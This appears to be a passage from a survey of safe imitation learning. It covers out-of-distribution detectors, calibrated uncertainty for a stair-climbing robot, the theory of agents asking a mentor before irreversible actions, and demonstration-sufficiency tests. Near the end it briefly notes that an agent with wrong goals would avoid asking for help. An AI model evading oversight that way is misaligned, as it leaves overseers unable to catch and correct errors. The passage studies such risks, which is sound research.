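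Both kinds of detector did poorly in a more recent test that Plaut describes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. An agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level, and compared rules for deciding when. Neither an ensemble nor SVDD, which also draws a boundary around familiar data, beat handing over at random. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually face. A simple rule, handing over when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, did better. Handing over with a fixed probability at every step also did better, but only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If the agent were pursuing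 a harmful goal, it would already have done the damage by the time it handed over.

A discriminator, such as the network in SafeQIL, is trained to distinguish the demonstrator's states from the learner's. Its only examples of unfamiliar states are ones the learner visited during training. Training does not determine its score for a state that neither visited, so it can classify a dangerous state as familiar.

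Evidential methods train a single network to predict its own uncertainty. *ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses one on a four-legged robot that climbs stairs. For each of the next five points on the robot's path, the network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution, from which the robot can compute an ellipse that should contain the right point 90% of the time. This takes one pass through the network instead of several. But training fits the ellipses to the network's errors on demonstrated views, so on an unfamiliar view the ellipse can be small even when the error is large.

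Dong and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways. They generate views from up to 20 cm to the side of the demonstrated path, turned by up to 30 degrees, and use the demonstrator's path as the target to return to. They also recalibrate the ellipses on separate data. If an ellipse with a stated coverage of 98% contains the right point only 90% of the time in that data, the robot uses that ellipse when it needs 90% coverage. The table shows the results on two staircases used in neither training nor recalibration, with the range over the five points.

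| Shifted views in training | Shifted views in recalibration | Actual coverage of "90%" ellipses | Area of ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 49–73% | 0.06–0.69 m² |
| No | Yes | 73–91% | 0.22–1.52 m² |
| Yes | Yes | 84–92% | 0.10–0.88 m² |

Recalibrating on the original demonstrations was not enough because the errors there were too small. Adding shifted views to both stages brought coverage close to the target without very large ellipses. On four test staircases, training with shifted views also cut human interventions from eight to one. The method still assumes that errors in deployment resemble those in the recalibration data, and small shifts around a demonstrated path do not represent a staircase with a missing step. Methods that recalibrate during deployment, such as ConformalDAgger, avoid this assumption, but they need someone to supply correct answers as they run.

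### Asking when errors are irreversible

Suppose an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to none. Without outside information, no learning method can tell them apart before it is too late. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask the demonstrator, called a "mentor" in the paper, what to do in the current state before acting.

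Let $q_t(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ causes no catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its chance of getting through all $T$ steps safely is their product, and its regret is how far this falls below the demonstrator's:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t(s_t,\pi_E(s_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t(s_t,a_t)$$

The goal is for this total to approach zero as $T$ grows. A low average is not enough, because an extra risk of 0.1% per step gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

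The main assumption, local generalisation, is that advice for one state is nearly as safe in a similar state:

$$\big|q_t(s,\pi_E(s)) - q_t(s,\pi_E(s'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|s-s'\|$$

Plaut and colleagues prove that this alone is not enough. The states can be divided into 10,000 narrow sections, each with its own safe action out of two, so that advice in one section does not help the agent choose in the next. With $L = 1$, a wrong action then has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But an agent that runs for a million steps and asks in only a few sections will guess wrongly in about half of the rest. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, although the demonstrator would have been perfectly safe. In general, if the share of steps on which an agent asks for advice falls to zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

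They therefore also assume that the demonstrator's policy is deterministic and belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary online learning. The class must have a finite VC dimension, which measures how many patterns of action it can produce, and the states must not concentrate too heavily in small regions. A stricter limit on the class (finite Littlestone dimension) removes the condition on the states. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a general version of the algorithm:

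1. An ordinary learning method proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the demonstrator chose that same action.
3. If the distance to that state is more than $\varepsilon$, the agent asks and does what the demonstrator says.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, and occasionally asks anyway to keep training the learning method.

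When the agent makes a mistake, the demonstrator has chosen the same action in a state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the agent's, so the mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. The learning method limits the number of mistakes. With $L = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 20 mistakes, the total extra risk is at most 2%.

With the best choice of $\varepsilon$, the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks both shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, which the table leaves out. Here $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state.

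| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, for a million steps | Steps needed to reduce the share to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

These are worst-case upper limits, and a real agent might ask much less often. But for a robot with a camera, they guarantee almost nothing. The theory shows that an agent can in principle learn safely while asking fewer and fewer questions.

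The 2024 result compares the agent with the demonstrator in the states the agent reaches, so it doesn't penalise the agent for reaching states the demonstrator might never have entered. The 2025 paper removes this weakness for MDPs. It compares the agent's total reward with what the demonstrator would have earned from the same starting state, and proves that the average loss per step and the rate of asking both approach zero, even though the agent is never reset.

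Local generalisation is the assumption most likely to fail near a hazard, since a step forward can be safe 30 cm from the top of the stairs and disastrous at 10 cm. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the state would place two such situations far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it needs the exact distances between states under it, which Plaut concedes in his research agenda is unrealistic. The detectors in the previous section are the practical substitutes, but the guarantee does not cover their errors.

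### Testing whether the demonstrations suffice

An agent can also check before deployment whether it needs more demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this with Bayesian reward inference, which BROIL also uses. A designer can sample rewards that fit the demonstrations and compute how much worse the learned policy performs under each one than the best policy for that reward. If the difference is below a chosen tolerance for, say, 95% of the sample, the agent has enough demonstrations.

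In the earlier example, a robot chooses between a short path, with two dirt steps and one step on unknown terrain, and a detour with six dirt steps. Suppose dirt is worth −0.15 per step and the unknown terrain is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 1. The short path loses nothing compared with the detour if the terrain is worth more than −0.6. In the worst 5% of cases, the terrain is worth less than −0.9 and the loss is more than 0.3. This exceeds a tolerance of 0.2, so the demonstrations are insufficient.

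Another hundred demonstrations on dirt would not change this result, but one demonstration at the choice between the two paths would show which is better, if the demonstrator is optimal. If the demonstrator takes the short path, the terrain is worth at least −0.6, and if they take the detour, it is worth at most −0.6. Either way, a robot that copies the choice loses nothing. The designer can therefore also use the calculation to decide which demonstration to request.

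Because the test relies on reward inference, it depends on the designer's prior and features, and passing it on a dry floor does not guarantee passing it on a wet one. ROIL's worst-case regret $t^*$ can be used as a similar test without a prior.

### Who can answer

All these methods need a demonstrator who can respond in time. Plaut accepts that people may be too slow to check each action and that one person can supervise only so many agents. He suggests that an agent should do something safe while it waits, such as nothing, and that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. A second AI system could answer faster, but it may fail in the same unfamiliar situations. He also grants that an agent with the wrong goals would avoid asking for help, and intends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent afterwards.

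If nobody can answer, the agent can stop. Plaut describes a 2025 experiment in which 12 language models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools. Instructions on when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not test a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the gain may come from being reminded about safety. Stopping is also unsafe in situations where inaction causes harm.

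In the experiments, the demonstrator usually knew more than the learner. The Super Mario demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of each action, while the learner saw only the screen. Lauffer and colleagues used a stronger model as the demonstrator, and suggest that it could be replaced by people, a model given hints the learner lacks, or the same model with more computing time. Even a demonstrator much slower than the learner can correct it during training, when the task can be paused.

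None of this work shows how to get good answers when the agent understands the situation better than anyone it could ask. The theory of asking for help allows an imperfect demonstrator, but it guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as that demonstrator. Plaut and colleagues mention a stronger 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy, which shows that an agent can eventually reach the best possible reward if the demonstrator takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result requires finitely many states and hypotheses about the world, and it still depends on a demonstrator who can tell which actions are safe.
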